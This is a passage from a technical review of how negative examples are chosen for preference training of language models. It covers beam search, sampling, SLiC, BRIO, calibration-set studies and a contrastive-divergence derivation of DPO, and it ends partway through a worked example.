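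With longer responses, neither method acts directly on the probability of the whole text. Zhang, Duckworth and colleagues (2020), in *Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation*, give an example with two possible first tokens, A and B, each with probability 0.5. A leads to two complete texts with probabilities of 0.4 and 0.1, and B leads to two with 0.25 each. Squaring the four probabilities and rescaling them would give A a probability of 0.58. Squaring token by token leaves A at 0.5, because A and B are equally likely at every temperature. A low temperature therefore favours texts that are likely at each step, which are slightly different from the texts that are likely as a whole.

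Zhang, Duckworth and colleagues paired texts sampled at a temperature of 0.7 with texts of the same total likelihood from unmodified sampling, and human raters clearly preferred the texts sampled at 0.7. So two negatives with equal sampling probabilities may still differ in quality because different decoders produced them.

### Stochastic beam search

Random sampling can draw the same response many times, especially at low temperatures, and duplicates add nothing to a pool. In *Stochastic Beams and Where to Find Them*, Kool, van Hoof and Welling (2019) sample without replacement, so once a response is in the pool, later draws come only from the other responses, with their probabilities rescaled. The method adds a random number to the log-probability of every possible response and keeps the $k$ responses with the highest totals. If the random numbers follow a Gumbel distribution, these responses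 are an exact sample without replacement.

There are too many possible responses to list, so the algorithm runs a beam search on the noisy totals. It scores each unfinished response by the highest noisy total among its completions, which it can draw without generating them. If an unfinished response falls outside the top $k$, none of its completions can be in the top $k$, so the search can drop it. The resulting candidates are all different, as in beam search, but an unlikely response can still be included if its random number is high.

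In the example with four responses, a beam search of width three would always return A, B and C. Three random draws with replacement include D about 14% of the time, while three draws without replacement include it about 25% of the time. Drawing without replacement therefore makes rare responses more common in the pool. If the worst candidate is then used as the negative, it will more often be a response that the model rarely generates.

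Kool and colleagues compared four methods on 3,003 English-French test sentences, with 5, 10 or 20 translations for each. At equal diversity, stochastic beam search had higher average and maximum BLEU than diverse beam search. Ordinary sampling had higher average BLEU but lower diversity, perhaps because it drew good translations repeatedly. These results again describe the candidates themselves. The gap between good and bad candidates also depends heavily on temperature. At a temperature of 1, a translation sampled from this 2017 model had an expected BLEU below 10.

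The method yields weights that can correct the bias that selection introduces, which the fixed list from a beam search does not allow. The weights account for how likely each response was to enter the sample. Kool and colleagues use them to estimate the model's average BLEU, and Nomand and colleagues apply the same kind of correction to pairs.

### The likeliest text is often poor

Both kinds of beam search rely on the assumption that likely text is good text. Zhang, Duckworth and colleagues tested this with the 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2, a language model from 2019. They selected 100 continuations of news texts and other passages, with a wide range of likelihoods, and asked crowdworkers to rate them on a five-point scale from "Terrible" to "High Quality".

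Ratings rose with log-probability up to about −58 and then fell. For the 30-token continuations used in the experiments, that is about −1.9 per token. Very unlikely continuations were nonsense, and very likely ones often repeated themselves. In one example, a reasonable continuation of a report about the Atlanta Falcons had a log-probability of −74, while another, at −14, soon began copying the report's opening sentence. The study calls this pattern the likelihood trap.

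A repetitive text can have both a wide score gap and a higher probability than any single good text, but the benefit of lowering its probability depends on the decoding method that people will use after training. Fewer than 0.5% of GPT-2's random samples had log-probabilities above the turning point, because good texts are so much more numerous. Users will therefore seldom see repetitive texts if they sample at random, but may see them constantly if they decode with a wide beam.

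The turning point would be different for another model, and it wasn't stable even within GPT-2. A cutoff at −58 removed almost no samples for some prompts and nearly half for others. Setting a fixed likelihood limit for negatives across all prompts is likely to cause the same problem.

### Sequence likelihood calibration

In *Calibrating Sequence Likelihood Improves Conditional Language Generation*, Zhao, Khalman and colleagues (2022) tested how the decoding method affects training. Their method, SLiC, which predates DPO by a year, starts with a model already trained to write summaries. It generates 15 candidates for each training document and scores each candidate $y_i$ by its similarity $s_i$ to the human-written reference, computed from the model's own internal representations of the two texts. Further training then makes better candidates more likely than worse ones.

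Zhao and colleagues tried four losses. In a randomly drawn pair of candidates, $y_+$ is the one with the higher score and $y_-$ is the other; $\beta$ is a constant. The list loss orders candidates from best to worst, so $y_i$ scores higher than $y_j$ when $i<j$.

$$L_{\text{rank}}=\max\big(0,\;\beta-\log\pi(y_+)+\log\pi(y_-)\big)$$

$$L_{\text{margin}}=\max\big(0,\;\beta(s_+-s_-)-\log\pi(y_+)+\log\pi(y_-)\big)$$

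$$L_{\text{list}}=\sum_{i<j}\max\big(0,\;\beta(j-i)-\log\pi(y_i)+\log\pi(y_j)\big)$$

$$L_{\text{reward}}=-\sum_i s_i\,q_i,\qquad q_i=\frac{\pi(y_i)}{\sum_j\pi(y_j)}$$

The rank loss requires the same lead in log-probability for every pair, while the margin loss requires a lead proportional to the score gap, much like Chiang's loss. Neither loss has any further effect once a pair has the required lead. A second term in the training objective keeps the model close to its starting state or to the reference summaries.

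The table below shows the improvement over the starting model in an overall score based on ROUGE, which measures how many words and word sequences a summary shares with the reference. The experiments used a model of about 500 million parameters, and the figures are averages over four datasets: news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, BBC articles (XSUM), Reddit stories, and chat dialogues (SAMSum). Other settings differ between rows, so the figures are comparable only within a row.

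| What varied | Improvement |
|---|---|
| Decoding method | Beam search 3.70%, nucleus sampling 3.51%, diverse beam search 3.26% |
| Loss | Rank 4.27%, margin 3.63%, list 3.49%, reward 3.47% |
| Extra term | KL divergence 4.09%, cross-entropy 4.06%, none 3.48% |
| Similarity score | ROUGE 3.26%, internal representations 3.20%, token embeddings 1.64% |
| Starting checkpoint | Chosen by perplexity 4.93%, chosen by ROUGE 3.96% |

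Beam search scored highest on average and equalled or beat diverse beam search on 11 of the 12 individual ROUGE figures, but the differences were small. Diverse beam search achieved nearly 90% of beam search's gain, nucleus sampling was slightly ahead on the Reddit stories, and the choice of decoder made less difference than any of the other four choices in the table. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the best method depends on the dataset. These results are weak evidence for beam search and fairly good evidence that the decoder mattered little in this setting.

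One reason may lie in the loss. The decoding comparison used the reward loss, and if we treat the scores as fixed, its gradient gives the update direction

$$-\nabla L_{\text{reward}}=\sum_{i<j}q_i\,q_j\,(s_i-s_j)\big(\nabla\log\pi(y_i)-\nabla\log\pi(y_j)\big)$$

This is the pairwise identity from the first section, restricted to the pool. A candidate whose log-probability is 5 lower than another's has about 1/148 of the other's weight, so any very unlikely texts that a decoder adds to the pool would hardly affect training. The rank loss doesn't give unlikely texts less weight in this way, and neither does DPO at the start of training, so the decoder could matter more for them. The comparison doesn't test that.

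The loss comparison is also relevant to the score gap, because the rank loss did best even though it ignores the size of the gap. Zhao and colleagues infer that the order of the candidates matters more than their exact scores. The similarity score they used is a rough measure of quality, so its errors may hurt a loss that relies on its exact values. A more accurate score might favour the margin loss.

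### Matching the decoder in training and in use

In another experiment, Zhao and colleagues varied the decoding method for both the training candidates and the test-time summaries. The figures are ROUGE-1 scores, which measure overlap in single words. At test time, the system generates ten candidates and outputs the most likely one.

| Training candidates | Decoding at test time | CNN/Daily Mail | XSUM | Reddit | SAMSum |
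|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Beam search | 44.58 | 47.29 | 25.51 | 53.70 |
| Beam search | Beam search | 46.81 | 47.83 | 30.31 | 54.63 |
| Nucleus sampling | Beam search | 46.39 | 47.78 | 31.02 | 54.25 |
| None | Nucleus sampling | 44.28 | 46.06 | 23.45 | 50.69 |
| Beam search | Nucleus sampling | 45.46 | 46.39 | 28.90 | 53.99 |
| Nucleus sampling | Nucleus sampling | 45.73 | 46.91 | 30.69 | 54.02 |

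Using the same decoder to generate candidates and to test the model worked better in seven of the eight comparisons. The exception was again Reddit, where candidates from nucleus sampling were better under both test decoders. Most of the differences are below one point, much smaller than the gain from calibration itself on Reddit. Still, the pattern fits the argument about on-policy negatives, that the most useful mistakes to correct are those the model makes under the decoding method people will actually use. Chat models usually answer by random sampling, so SLiC's preference for beam search may not carry over to them.

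Calibration also removed the harm from wide beams. Before calibration, widening the beam from 1 to 20 lowered ROUGE-1 on the Reddit stories from 27.78 to 24.10, a drop that resembles the likelihood trap. After calibration on beam-search candidates, the most likely summaries were no longer the bad ones, and the score was 30.00 with a beam of 1 and 30.02 with a beam of 20.

### BRIO and the case for diverse candidates

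BRIO, a summarization system that Yixin Liu and colleagues published in 2022, ranks candidates by ROUGE or a similar metric and trains with the list loss above, alongside ordinary training on the reference. Zhao and colleagues cite BRIO among the reranking systems that often worked best with diverse beam search, and note that their own result was the opposite.

The two findings are compatible because reranking and calibration use candidates for different purposes. A reranker chooses one summary from a finished list, so it benefits when at least one candidate is very good and the candidates are not near-copies of each other. Calibration trains a model to change its own probabilities, so it benefits more from an accurate ordering of the texts the model is likely to produce. BRIO does both, since it can also serve as a generator.

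The published results of BRIO and SLiC don't establish which decoder produces better negatives. On the CNN and Daily Mail articles, BRIO reached a ROUGE-1 of 47.78 with 340 million parameters, and SLiC reached 47.97 with 2 billion. The systems differ in size, pretraining, loss and scoring as well as in decoding. Both also date from a period when researchers trained a separate model for each task and judged it by overlap with a reference. Finding out which decoder gives the best DPO pairs for a current chat model would require training the same model on equally large pools from each decoder, and neither SLiC nor BRIO makes a comparison close to this.

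### Filtering by likelihood after decoding

The decoder need not do all the work of keeping negatives likely. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning*, add a weight to the DPO loss that depends on the negative's average log-probability per token, $\bar\ell$:

$$w=\sigma\!\left(\frac{\bar\ell-\ell_{\text{floor}}}{\tau}\right)$$

The weight multiplies the negative's part of the implicit-reward difference. For example, with a floor of −2 and $\tau=0.5$, a negative at −1 per token gets a weight of 0.88 and one at −4 gets 0.02. The weighting is meant to prevent the squeezing effect, in which pushing down unlikely responses moves probability to the model's most likely response.

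They trained a model with 72 billion parameters to caption photographs. On COCO, plain DPO scored 33.5 in BLEU-4, below the 35.2 of supervised training alone. The two were nearly level on CIDEr, a metric designed for captions, at 136.9 and 136.5. The full method reached 39.6 in BLEU-4. Its negatives came from GPT-4o, a separate model, which made small changes to each chosen caption. They were hard because their text was so similar to the chosen captions, and neither beam search nor sampling from the model in training produced them. The drop in BLEU-4 under plain DPO is therefore not evidence against beam search.

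The ablations are more informative about likelihood. When Zhang, Cai and colleagues stopped filtering out extremely unlikely negatives, BLEU-4 fell to 36.1, slightly below the 36.7 they obtained without preference training. On two broader tests of image understanding, the unfiltered version still scored slightly higher than the version without preference training. Replacing the adaptive weight with a constant lowered BLEU-4 by only 0.4 points. The filter therefore seems to have contributed much more than the weight on BLEU-4, although the researchers name the weight as the main source of their gains.

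### Combining diverse beams with a minimum gap

Xia, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *SEE2REFINE*, use diverse beam search in a recent DPO pipeline. They train language models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters to design signals by which a self-driving vehicle can communicate with people nearby, using a light bar, a pair of mechanical eyes or a mechanical arm. A program turns each design into an animation, and a vision-language model grades it. One round of training has four steps:

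1. Choose 20% of the traffic scenarios, giving priority to those where even the best design scores low or where the best and worst designs score nearly the same.
2. For each, generate six designs by diverse beam search, with six groups of one beam each.
3. Discard designs in an invalid format, grade the rest, and add them to a shared database.
4. For each scenario, pair the best design in the database with the worst if their scores differ by at least 4.0. Add some further pairs from among those with the widest gaps.

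Six groups of one beam is the most exploratory setting, and Vijayakumar and colleagues found it best. The first step does extra decoding for scenarios whose pools offer too little contrast, which is a sensible use of limited resources because every design must be animated and graded.

The grade multiplies two ratings on a nine-point scale and adds four more such ratings, so it runs from 5 to 117, and the minimum gap of 4.0 is less than 4% of that range. The threshold removes near-ties, but the rule of pairing best with worst has more influence on which negatives the model is trained on.

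Diverse beam search keeps the new candidates fairly likely, but the pairs can come from anywhere in the database, which also holds designs from earlier rounds and from the three larger models that first filled it. The worst design for a scenario may therefore be one that the current model no longer produces or never would have produced. PRO's store of old translations caused the same problem. See2Refine's format check removes malformed designs but not well-formed ones that have become unlikely. Xia and colleagues report that the trained models outperformed designers that relied on prompts alone, both in the automatic grades and in a study with 18 participants. That result supports the pipeline as a whole and cannot be credited to diverse beam search in particular.

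## Scientific summarization: an experiment that varied gap and likelihood separately

Adams, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *What are the Desired Characteristics of Calibration Sets?*, compared selection rules for long medical and scientific summaries. To make the comparison fair, they kept the training method and candidate pool fixed and changed only which candidates the model trained on. For each training document, they built a pool of candidate summaries, picked four by some rule, and trained an existing summarizer further on those four. They then repeated the run with a different rule. They did this for two goals, relevance (covering the same content as a human-written reference) and faithfulness (making only claims that the source document supports).

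### The documents and the candidate pools

| Dataset | Task | Training documents | Tokens per source | Tokens per reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical | Summarize a hospital stay from the patient's notes | 41,705 | 8,175 | 416 |
| Chemistry | Write the abstract of a chemistry paper | 115,956 | 5,364 | 216 |
| Biomedical | Write the abstract of a PubMed paper | 119,924 | 3,092 | 205 |

The clinical references are the noisiest because they often include information missing from the available notes. Adams and colleagues trained two long-document summarizers from 2022, PRIMERA and LongT5, to imitate the references. They used PRIMERA, which performed better, for the experiments. Its input was limited to 4,096 tokens, about half of an average clinical record.

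The relevance pool held 20 summaries, ten from each model, all generated by diverse beam search. Since that method searches for likely text, even the lowest-ranked summaries in the pool are probably fairly likely.

The faithfulness pool held 66 texts, none written by the model in training. The six positives were the reference and five GPT-3 paraphrases of it. The 60 negatives were damaged versions of the reference. For 20 of them, a biomedical language model filled in blanks left by removing a quarter or three quarters of the noun phrases. For the other 40, a program replaced half or all of the names and numbers with others of the same kind, taken either from the same source document or from elsewhere in the collection. These negatives are hard in the sense that their text is similar to the reference, but their likelihood varies, since a random swap can produce nonsense while the language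 model usually fills a blank plausibly.

### Two goals, two losses

For relevance, Adams and colleagues used the list loss of *BRIO* (2022), with length-adjusted log-likelihoods and a required lead of only 0.001 per rank. Suppose that the metric ranks four candidates from best to worst and that the model gives them log-likelihoods per token of −0.50, −0.52, −0.60 and −0.70. The model's ranking matches the metric's and every gap exceeds the required lead, so the loss is zero. If the model's ranking had the last two swapped, one pair would contribute to the update. If the whole ranking were reversed, all six pairs would contribute, each with the same coefficient. Greater disagreement between the rankings therefore generally means a larger change to the model's probabilities.

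For faithfulness they used a contrastive loss, in which the probability of a summary does not appear. The model's internal states for a summary are averaged and transformed into a vector, and the loss compares these vectors by cosine similarity (sim). For two positives $p_1,p_2$ and two negatives $n_1,n_2$, a typical term is

$$-\log\frac{e^{\text{sim}(p_1,p_2)/\tau}}{e^{\text{sim}(p_1,n_1)/\tau}+e^{\text{sim}(p_1,n_2)/\tau}}$$

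where the constant $\tau$ controls how sharply the loss reacts to differences in similarity. Training pulls the positives together and pushes the negatives away from them. The probability of a negative changes only indirectly, because the same parameters produce both the vectors and the text. Both training objectives also include ordinary training on the reference.

### The selection strategies

Adams and colleagues compared 14 strategies for relevance. Some selected candidates by metric score (from both ends of the scale, the middle, the bottom or the top), and others by the width of the score gap, by how much the wording varied, or by length. Three used the model's beam order, taking the top four candidates, the bottom four, or two from each end. The last strategy drew four at random. Every strategy used the metric to order the four candidates, so even the random sets had labels that were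 correct by that metric.

The widest-gap rule maximizes the average gap between neighbours in the ranking. For four scores $r_1\ge r_2\ge r_3\ge r_4$, that average is $(r_1-r_4)/3$, so it does not depend on the middle two. All 153 sets that contain both the best and the worst of the 20 candidates therefore tie for first place.

The experiment tested nine strategies for faithfulness, each choosing two positives and two negatives. The "hard" strategy chose the positives with the lowest log-likelihood per token and the negatives with the highest, and the "easy" strategy did the reverse. The widest-gap strategy chose the most faithful positives and the least faithful negatives.

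### Results for relevance

The relevance score combines two versions of ROUGE with BERTScore, which compares texts by their representations in a language model. It is scaled so that zero is the score before calibration and one unit is one standard deviation of the pre-calibration scores.

| Candidates selected | Clinical | Chemistry | Biomedical | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top four beams | .287 | .066 | .030 | .128 |
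| Both ends of the metric scale | .263 | .049 | .039 | .117 |
| Random | .220 | .081 | .028 | .110 |
| Widest gap | .235 | .062 | .032 | .110 |
| Two top and two bottom beams | .260 | .029 | .030 | .106 |
| Narrowest gap | .158 | .028 | .014 | .067 |
| Bottom four beams | .101 | .059 | .025 | .062 |
| Middle of the metric scale | .028 | .015 | .030 | .024 |

On average, likely candidates did twice as well as unlikely ones, and wide gaps did better than narrow ones. But almost all of the likely candidates' advantage comes from the clinical notes, where they led by .186, compared with .007 and .005 on the other two datasets. The advantage of wide gaps is smaller on average but appears in all three datasets, at .077, .034 and .018.

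Random selection scored as well on average as choosing the widest gap, and nearly as well as choosing the top beams. On chemistry, it scored best of all 14 strategies. Choosing four middling or four nearly equal candidates lost much of the benefit, so the results give more reason to avoid clearly bad sets like these than to look for an ideal one.

Adams and colleagues also measured the properties of every selected set and correlated them with the results. The average score gap correlated with relevance after training at .48 for clinical notes, .29 for chemistry and .38 for biomedical papers. The average quality of the candidates correlated at .12, −.10 and −.51. The researchers conclude that the gap matters more than the absolute level. None of these correlations is significant at the 5% level, which with 14 strategies requires a magnitude above about .53. The gap correlations are positive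 on all three datasets, but this is only weak evidence that the gap matters.

Length explains part of the gains too. Before calibration, PRIMERA's clinical summaries averaged 119 tokens, against 416 for the references, and training on the longest candidates gave .255 on relevance, compared with .181 for the shortest. On biomedical papers, the summaries were already slightly longer than the references, and the shortest candidates did better, at .033 against .017. A selection strategy could therefore raise the relevance score by correcting the length.

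### Results for faithfulness

The faithfulness score compares the summary with the source document instead of the reference. It combines two similarity measures with FactScore, which uses a model trained to check scientific claims to evaluate each sentence.

| Candidates selected | Clinical | Chemistry | Biomedical | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard: unlikely positives, likely negatives | .174 | .215 | .147 | .179 |
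| Least varied wording | .315 | .101 | .093 | .170 |
| Narrowest gap | .297 | .112 | .039 | .149 |
| Random | .133 | .085 | .165 | .128 |
| Widest gap | .313 | .011 | .018 | .114 |
| Easy: likely positives, unlikely negatives | .177 | .002 | .071 | .083 |

The easy strategy's result is .083 in the study's table but −.083 in its text. The positive figure matches the average of the three datasets, so easy sets still improved faithfulness, though by less than half as much as hard sets.

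Again, one dataset, chemistry, accounts for most of the average lead of hard sets over easy ones. On clinical notes the two were level, and the hard strategy ranked seventh of nine. On biomedical papers, random selection beat the hard strategy. After training on chemistry papers, faithfulness had a correlation of −.91 with the likelihood gap (the average log-likelihood of the positives minus that of the negatives), which is strong even for nine strategies. The correlation was also negative in the other datasets, but weaker.

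The clinical result may be due more to the metric than to the negatives. FactScore, one part of the faithfulness score, averaged 0.52 for the clinical references and for every type of damaged reference, even when the program had replaced every name and number. On chemistry papers, the same replacement lowered FactScore from 0.76 to 0.65.

The hard and easy strategies also differ in their positives, so the negatives may not account for the whole effect. PRIMERA had already been trained on each reference, so the reference was probably among the more likely positives, and hard sets may have contained more paraphrases. Likelihood is also confounded with score gap, because the blanks filled by the language model damaged faithfulness on chemistry papers less than the swaps did and probably had higher likelihood too.

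### What expert readers found

Four of the researchers, all with doctorates in chemistry-related fields, compared the abstracts that three systems generated for 25 chemistry papers. They marked every error and ranked the three abstracts for each paper by relevance, with 1 as the best.

| System | Errors per abstract | Average relevance rank |
|---|---|---|
| Before calibration | 3.24 | 2.04 |
| Calibrated for relevance (random selection) | 3.10 | 1.85 |
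| Calibrated for faithfulness (hard selection) | 1.90 | 2.12 |

Training on likely negatives reduced errors by about 40%, which is good evidence that the automatic score measured something real on this dataset. Some of the drop may come from shorter abstracts. In the one set of outputs that Adams and colleagues print in full, the most faithful abstract is by far the shortest, and they note that its length limited its errors. Overall, summary length and the faithfulness score correlated at −.75.

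The readers saw no abstracts from the easy strategy, so their judgments don't show that likely negatives work better than unlikely ones. They do support the trade-off between the two goals. The hard strategy lowered the automatic relevance score on chemistry by .233, and the readers also ranked its abstracts last for relevance, though by a small margin.

### When surprise helps

Adams and colleagues conclude that candidates should be likely under the model for both relevance and faithfulness, though for faithfulness this can only apply to the negatives, since the hard strategy picks unlikely positives. They call a candidate set surprising if the model's ranking by likelihood disagrees with the metric's ranking by quality. Before calibration, they conclude, the model should mostly agree with the metric for relevance but disagree with it for faithfulness.

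The evidence for agreement comes from the clinical notes, where the degree of agreement in the selected sets correlated at .52 with relevance after training, compared with .45 for the candidates' average position in the beam. That difference is too small to show that agreement matters more than likelihood. The evidence for surprise comes mainly from chemistry; on clinical notes, hard and easy sets produced equal faithfulness. So the study's contrast between the tasks is also largely a contrast between datasets.

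Agreement can't be the only aim, because the model learns nothing from a set it already ranks with the required margins. The result makes more sense as a preference for small corrections.

### Three possible reasons for the difference

Adams and colleagues suggest that the loss is responsible. The ranking loss acts directly on the probabilities of whole summaries, so a set that contradicts the model's ranking forces large changes and may damage what the model learned from the references. The contrastive loss acts on internal vectors and does not change those probabilities at first. The way the ranking loss counts wrongly ordered pairs fits this explanation, but Adams and colleagues never swap the losses between the tasks, and they say the metric could be responsible instead.

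A second explanation is that the labels differ in reliability. Suppose that a relevance metric orders a pair correctly 70% of the time, and that the model's likelihoods do so 70% of the time, independently. When the two agree, the metric's order is right 84% of the time. When they disagree, it is right only half the time, so the pair is useless for training. (The percentages are invented, and real errors would overlap.) But a damaged reference is nearly always worse than the original, because someone added the errors deliberately. If the model finds it more likely than the positive, the model is wrong, and the pair is worth training on. If this explanation is right, surprising pairs help whenever the labels are reliable, whatever the loss.

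The source of the negatives could also explain the difference. Diverse beam search had already removed most unlikely text from the relevance pool, whereas the faithfulness pool ranged from subtle errors to random substitutions. So choosing likely negatives from the faithfulness pool mostly means choosing mistakes a summarizer might make. This agrees with the pairwise identity, in which a negative's weight rises with its sampling probability.

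Separating the three would require changing one at a time. *BRIDO* (2025) takes a step towards this by keeping BRIO's ranking loss but scoring each candidate by its overlap with both the reference and the other candidates. The conjecture is that invented details will appear in only a few candidates. This applies the relevance loss to a score meant to reduce hallucination. Comparing surprising and unsurprising sets under that score would provide evidence about the loss.

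### Later tests with larger models

The closest later experiments use DPO, which, like the ranking loss, acts on the probabilities of whole texts. *SCOPE* (Duong, Le Bronnec et al., 2025) trained Llama-2 and Mistral models to be faithful to their input, with the human reference as the chosen response. It generated each negative response one token at a time, using two models. The next token came from a fine-tuned model that could see the input with probability $1-\alpha$, and from the original model, which could see only the text so far, with probability $\alpha$. At $\alpha=0$ the negative is an ordinary output of the fine-tuned model, which DPO then trains further. As $\alpha$ rises, the negative strays further from the input.

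When $\alpha$ was low, training pushed down the probabilities of both the negative and the reference, and the outputs became repetitive. When $\alpha$ was high, the model could easily tell the two apart and learned little. Values between 0.4 and 0.6 worked best. The most likely negatives were therefore harmful under DPO, which supports the view that the loss matters. But an ordinary output may contain no error, so lowering $\alpha$ also shrinks the quality gap, and the experiment doesn't show whether the higher probability or the smaller gap caused the harm. The product of probability and gap would also predict a best value in the middle.

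Duong and colleagues also tested CLIFF, the 2021 method by Cao and Wang whose contrastive loss Adams and colleagues had adopted. On the XSUM news articles, CLIFF raised the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2's score on AlignScore, an automatic measure of faithfulness, from 56.3 to 57.5, while SCOPE raised it to 65.1. On medical articles, CLIFF lowered the score from 46.9 to 45.6, while SCOPE raised it to 58.2. The methods differ in their negatives as well as their losses, but these results give little reason to expect large gains from the older contrastive loss in a newer model.

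Liu, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage-Controlled Preference Mining from Noisy Claim Verification for Evidence-Grounded Generation*, again studied hospital-stay summaries, using Llama-3.1-8B. They took negatives from the model's own outputs, sampling eight summaries per prompt. A second model, the verifier, checked each claim against the patient's records. The rule for selecting pairs required a minimum gap in a combined quality score, a similar number of claims in both summaries, and few contradicted claims in the chosen one. They then removed parts of the rule and trained three models for each version, always on the same 1,513 prompts.

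| Selection rule | Extra contradicted claims in the negative | Extra claims in the chosen summary | Contradicted claims after training, judged by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full rule | 4.28 | 0.13 | 7.4% |
| No limit on contradictions in the chosen summary, none required in the negative | 4.30 | 0.37 | 7.1% |
| No controls on length or repetition | 4.75 | −1.56 | 8.6% |
| Random pairs with random labels | 0.08 | −0.09 | 10.2% |

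The rule with the widest gap in contradictions did worse than the full rule. Part of the gap arose because its chosen summaries contained fewer claims, and the trained models repeated themselves about five times as much. The random version chose both the summaries and their labels by chance, so its poor result shows that the verifier's judgments carried information. This does not contradict the 2023 study, where random selection did well, because the metric still ranked the candidates there.

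The gap also had to compensate for a weak verifier. Only about 29% of the verifier's most confident contradiction flags were correct on the development data, but whole summaries that differed by several flags still made useful pairs. Liu and colleagues did not select by likelihood, so their study does not test whether surprise matters.

Work on general preference data has not settled that question either. *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) favours pairs with a small gap in implicit reward under a DPO-trained model, arguing that these give larger gradients. *Principled Data Selection for Alignment* (2025) reports better results after dropping pairs that are too difficult for the model. Both train with DPO, so the loss type can't explain why one favours difficult pairs and the other avoids them, but they may count different pairs as difficult. Implicit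 reward also differs from the likelihood Adams and colleagues used, because it measures change from a reference model.

*Less is More* (2025) finds almost no correlation, across four datasets, between the gap in implicit reward and the gap in score from a separate reward model. A wide score gap is therefore a poor indicator of whether a model already ranks the pair correctly. The study uses both gaps together to select its pairs.

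## Contrastive learning: drawing negatives that the current model rates highly

Most of the studies so far started with a rule for choosing negatives and tested it. Contrastive learning, an older branch of statistics and machine learning, provides a theoretical argument for choosing negatives that the current model rates highly.

### Learning a distribution by telling data from noise

Suppose we want a model of English sentences. We can easily build a function that gives every sentence a positive score, but to turn the scores into probabilities we must divide them by their sum over all possible sentences. This sum, called the normalizing constant, is impossible to compute, like $Z$ in the derivation of DPO.

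Noise-contrastive estimation, which Gutmann and Hyvärinen introduced in 2010, avoids the sum by turning the problem into classification. We mix real sentences with an equal number of fake ones from a known noise distribution and train the model to tell them apart. The best possible classifier gives a sentence $y$ the probability

$$P(\text{real}\mid y)=\frac{p_{\text{data}}(y)}{p_{\text{data}}(y)+p_{\text{noise}}(y)}$$

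of being real. Since we know $p_{\text{noise}}$, we can solve for $p_{\text{data}}$, so a model that classifies as well as possible has learned the data distribution.

Any noise that covers the data would work with unlimited samples, but with a limited number, a model learns more from noise that is close to the data. If the fakes are random strings of letters, the model can spot them by their spelling and never learn grammar, whereas real sentences with their words shuffled force it to learn word order. Fakes that are easy to spot also contribute little to the gradient, because each example is weighted by the probability that the classifier gives to the wrong answer. A fake that the classifier identifies with 99% confidence has a weight of only 0.01.

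Contrastive divergence, a method that Hinton published in 2002, starts from the likelihood itself. For a model $p(y)=e^{f(y)}/Z$, the gradient of the log-likelihood of an observed item $y_0$ is

$$\nabla\log p(y_0)=\nabla f(y_0)-\mathbb E_{y\sim p}\big[\nabla f(y)\big]$$

Training raises the score of the observed item and lowers the scores of items to which the model assigns high probability. Lowering those scores requires samples from the model. Contrastive divergence approximates these samples by starting at a real data item and taking a few random steps, often only one, towards items with high scores under the model.

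### From likelihood to DPO

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Optimization via Contrastive Divergence*, apply these ideas to preference pairs. They call their method MC-PO, for Monte Carlo preference optimization. The derivation has five steps:

1. Treat the chosen response $y_0$ as a sample from the ideal model $\pi^*$, the reference model reweighted by the exponential of the true score.
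2. Approximate $\pi^*$ by $p_\theta(y)=\mu(y)\,e^{\hat r(y)}/Z_\theta$. Here $\hat r$ is the implicit reward, and $\mu$ is the proposal distribution, the source of the candidate responses.
3. Fit $p_\theta$ by maximum likelihood. Apart from a term that does not depend on $\theta$, the loss is $-\hat r(y_0)+\log Z_\theta$.
4. Estimate $Z_\theta$, which is the average of $e^{\hat r(y)}$ over responses from $\mu$, by the average over $y_0$ and $M$ candidates $y_1,\dots,y_M$.
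5. Substitute the estimate and drop the constant $\log(M+1)$, which leaves

$$\mathcal L=-\log\frac{e^{\hat r(y_0)}}{\sum_{i=0}^{M}e^{\hat r(y_i)}}$$

With one candidate, this becomes $-\log\sigma\big(\hat r(y_0)-\hat r(y_1)\big)$, which is the DPO loss. A negative in DPO therefore acts as a noise sample for estimating the normalizing constant.

The same loss also follows from a ranking version of noise-contrastive estimation. Hide one sample from $\pi^*$ among $M$ samples from $\mu$, with every position equally likely. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the real one is $y_0$ is

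$$\frac{\pi^*(y_0)/\mu(y_0)}{\sum_{i=0}^{M}\pi^*(y_i)/\mu(y_i)}$$

Replacing $\pi^*$ by $p_\theta$ cancels both $\mu$ and $Z_\theta$ and leaves the fraction in the loss above.

The derivation so far allows any candidate from $\mu$ as the negative. The preference for highly rated ones comes from the gradient of $\log Z_\theta$, which the candidates estimate as $\sum_i w_i\nabla\hat r(y_i)$, with weights

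$$w_i=\frac{e^{\hat r(y_i)}}{\sum_{j=0}^{M}e^{\hat r(y_j)}}$$

Candidates with high implicit rewards account for most of this sum, so MC-PO computes the weights with the current model and draws the negative at random according to them. Chen and colleagues call this procedure the kernel. As written, the kernel can also return $y_0$, which would make a pair with no gradient, but the implementation is meant to return a rejected response.

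MC-PO uses the implicit reward twice, first to sample a candidate and then to weight its gradient. If we drew one candidate with probability $w_i$ and gave it full weight, we would on average reproduce the gradient of the loss over all $M$ candidates. MC-PO instead uses the drawn candidate in the DPO loss, which multiplies its contribution by $\sigma\big(\hat r(y_i)-\hat r(y_0)\big)$. This factor also increases with the candidate's implicit reward, so MC-PO favours candidates with high implicit rewards more strongly than the likelihood argument requires.

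### When the kernel follows the sampling probability

In the version that Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) published under the same title, they describe MC-PO as sampling negatives in proportion to their log-likelihood under the current model. The formula does something different. Writing out the implicit reward gives

$$e^{\hat r(y)}=\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right)^{\beta}$$

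so the weight depends on how much training has changed a response's probability, whatever that probability was at the start. Before the first update every ratio is 1, and the kernel chooses uniformly from the list.

The source of the list matters too. If the list is long, the kernel returns a response $y$ with probability proportional to

$$\mu(y)\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right)^{\beta}$$

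This matches the current model's sampling probability throughout training if the reference model generates the candidates and $\beta=1$. For other values of $\beta$, the candidates would have to be drawn from a distribution proportional to $\pi_\theta^{1-\beta}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}^{\beta}$. When $\beta$ is small, this distribution is close to the current model's, so the candidates would have to be regenerated as training proceeds.

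The four responses from the first section illustrate the difference. Suppose training has raised the chosen response A from 0.30 to 0.45 and changed the three negatives as follows. The last three columns give shares among the negatives only.

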